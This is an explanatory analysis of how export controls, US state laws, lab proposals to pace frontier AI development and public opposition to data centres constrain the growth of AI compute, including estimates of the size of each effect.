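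Without the controls, Chinese companies might be buying about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia every three months, or 17 times Horinger's capacity. This rough estimate assumes that they would provide 20% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion quarterly revenue in late 2026, or about $21.5 billion, and pay the 2025 price of $16,600 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. The true number of chips could be well below this estimate, because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from networking equipment and China's government has pressed companies to use domestic chips. Chinese companies also already get some of this compute through smuggling and data centres abroad.

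Permission is a binding constraint for Chinese labs today, since they have money and Nvidia would like to sell to them. Lifting the controls would add much less to the world's total computing power, because TSMC's most advanced factories are full and most of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to other customers. Extra sales of the H200 could add some, because it uses an older process that is in less demand, but each chip still needs scarce memory.

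While chips are scarce, export controls on chips probably help American labs get more compute, since they exclude some of the richest competing buyers. They slow Chinese labs and may slightly speed up progress at the frontier. By contrast, if the United States and its allies lifted their controls on chipmaking equipment, China could build more factories and the world would eventually have more chips. But new factories take four to five years, and Chinese orders would compete with TSMC's for the same ASML machines.

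### Laws on disclosure and audits

American states have also passed laws aimed at frontier labs themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires labs to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

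None of these laws limits how much compute a lab may buy or use. SB 53 uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only to define which models count as frontier models. The costs are tiny compared with the labs' budgets. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in about 13 minutes. Repealing all three laws would add practically no compute in any year.

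The laws could still make later limits easier to enforce. To restrict dangerous training, a government has to know what each lab is training and have auditors who can check. Disclosure and audits provide part of this, though none of the three laws commits a state to restricting such training.

### Proposals to pace development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Developing these tools would not restrict any input to AI progress. If governments later used them, they would restrict AI-led research, and therefore both the labour and the compute that go into it.

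Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposed legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and give the government power to block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

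The power to block training would limit training compute one run at a time, while the wait would limit research labour, because the newest model could not yet work as a researcher. If a lab produced a much stronger model every six months and AI did all of its research, a 75-day wait would lengthen each cycle from about 180 days to 255, or by roughly 40%. The delay would be far smaller at a lab where people and older models still do most of the work. Labs would also keep receiving chips during the wait. A lab whose compute quadruples every year would have 26% more after a 60-day wait and 41% more after 90 days, so it could make up some of the lost time.

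On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is lower for stronger models. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

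A limit on perplexity would restrict the result of training rather than any one input. Once a lab reached the limit, it would gain nothing from more chips, better algorithms or better researchers if they only improved its models' predictions. Permission would then be the binding constraint in the strict sense, at least for training aimed at better prediction.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection especially weakens the case for using perplexity to limit compute, because reinforcement learning needn't make a model better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the limit could move its chips from pretraining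 to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry shaping the rules to suit itself, for example by making it hard for new competitors to enter. The charge is plausible because testing and audits have large fixed costs. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would equal about 0.1% of Anthropic's compute spending but 10% of the total budget of a company that spends $500 million.

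A wait before using a stronger model would have the opposite effect, since it would affect the leading labs first and give others time to catch up. Thresholds such as New York's, which exempt companies with less revenue, also answer part of the charge. The charge is therefore a stronger objection to costly testing requirements for every developer than to a wait at the frontier. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. As leaders of the largest AI companies, they could be sincerely worried or could share an interest in keeping others out.

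Critics can also object that American rules would not bind Chinese labs, so each wait would shrink the American lead. How much the lead shrinks would depend on where Chinese progress comes from. If American models improved more slowly, labs that learn mainly by copying or distilling them would also slow down after a delay, while labs with their own methods would close the gap. The international effort in *Pacing the Frontier* responds to this problem, but an agreement would need a way for each country to check the other's labs.

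### Whether software would escape a hardware cap

Better algorithms can raise effective compute on a fixed number of chips, so a hardware cap might achieve little. If a government froze training compute at today's level and software kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow at 42% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. If software improved tenfold a year, the figure would be 60%.

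The counterargument is that a freeze would also slow software progress, because labs need chips to run experiments and AI systems that do research, and some inventions deliver their full benefit only at a larger scale. In the AI Futures Model simulation, a lab that lost 90% of its compute slowed by a factor of about six, though this result follows largely from the model's assumptions.

This reply is much stronger for a limit on research compute than for a ban on construction. OpenAI and Anthropic have at most about a fifth of the world's installed compute, so even if no new capacity were built, they could in principle grow fivefold by outbidding other users. At fourfold growth a year, that would take about 14 months. Each lab could also move chips from serving customers to research. A construction ban imposed shortly before an AI-led acceleration would therefore leave the labs with plenty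 of hardware for that acceleration.

Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap the share of compute for capabilities research avoids this problem but is harder to enforce. Satellites can detect a new data centre, but finding out whether its chips are serving customers or testing a new training method requires access to the lab's records. Some work, such as generating training data, also looks much like serving a model.

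### Government help for construction

Governments also spend money and change rules to get more compute built. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres costs the state nearly $2 billion a year, according to Potomac Local News, and Ruddock cites an estimate that the cost of Texas's exemption is approaching $3.3 billion. Together the two exemptions equal less than 1% of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure. Tax breaks may decide which state gets a project, but they can have little effect on the total amount of compute built while chips and power are scarce. They have also become unpopular. Senate Democrats in Virginia tried to end or phase out the exemption in 2026, while the governor and House Democrats wanted to keep or reform it. Maine abolished its tax incentives after the governor vetoed the pause.

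Federal help addresses other stages. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The factory subsidies address a real shortage, but slowly, since a factory planned in 2022 might not produce chips until 2026 or 2027. Faster federal permits can help within a year or two when a federal review is delaying a project. They would not have saved the Digital Gateway, because the county's zoning decision was the problem.

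### Limits now and limits by decision

At the end of 2026, government restrictions and public opposition limit Chinese labs and particular American sites much more than they limit the world's total compute. If every state and county lifted its restrictions, little extra compute would appear before 2028, because most chips for 2027 already have buyers and much of the power equipment is on back order. From 2028, lifting them could add substantial compute, especially if power and buildings remain scarcer than chips.

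Governments could make permission the main limit much faster than they could remove the other limits. A law could block a training run on the day it came into force, while a subsidy for a chip factory takes years to produce any chips. Suppose the world's installed compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, with 55% of the new capacity going to the United States. If the United States added no compute that year and none of its share went elsewhere, the world's compute would grow only about 1.7-fold.

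No government has proposed anything that severe. Amodei's plan needs legislation, and one of the president's advisers has already attacked it. OpenAI's limits depend on labs agreeing to them and on finding a better measure than perplexity. Local opposition has the broadest support. In a poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But local opposition restricts buildings that would open in several years, and labs can still use the chips they have.
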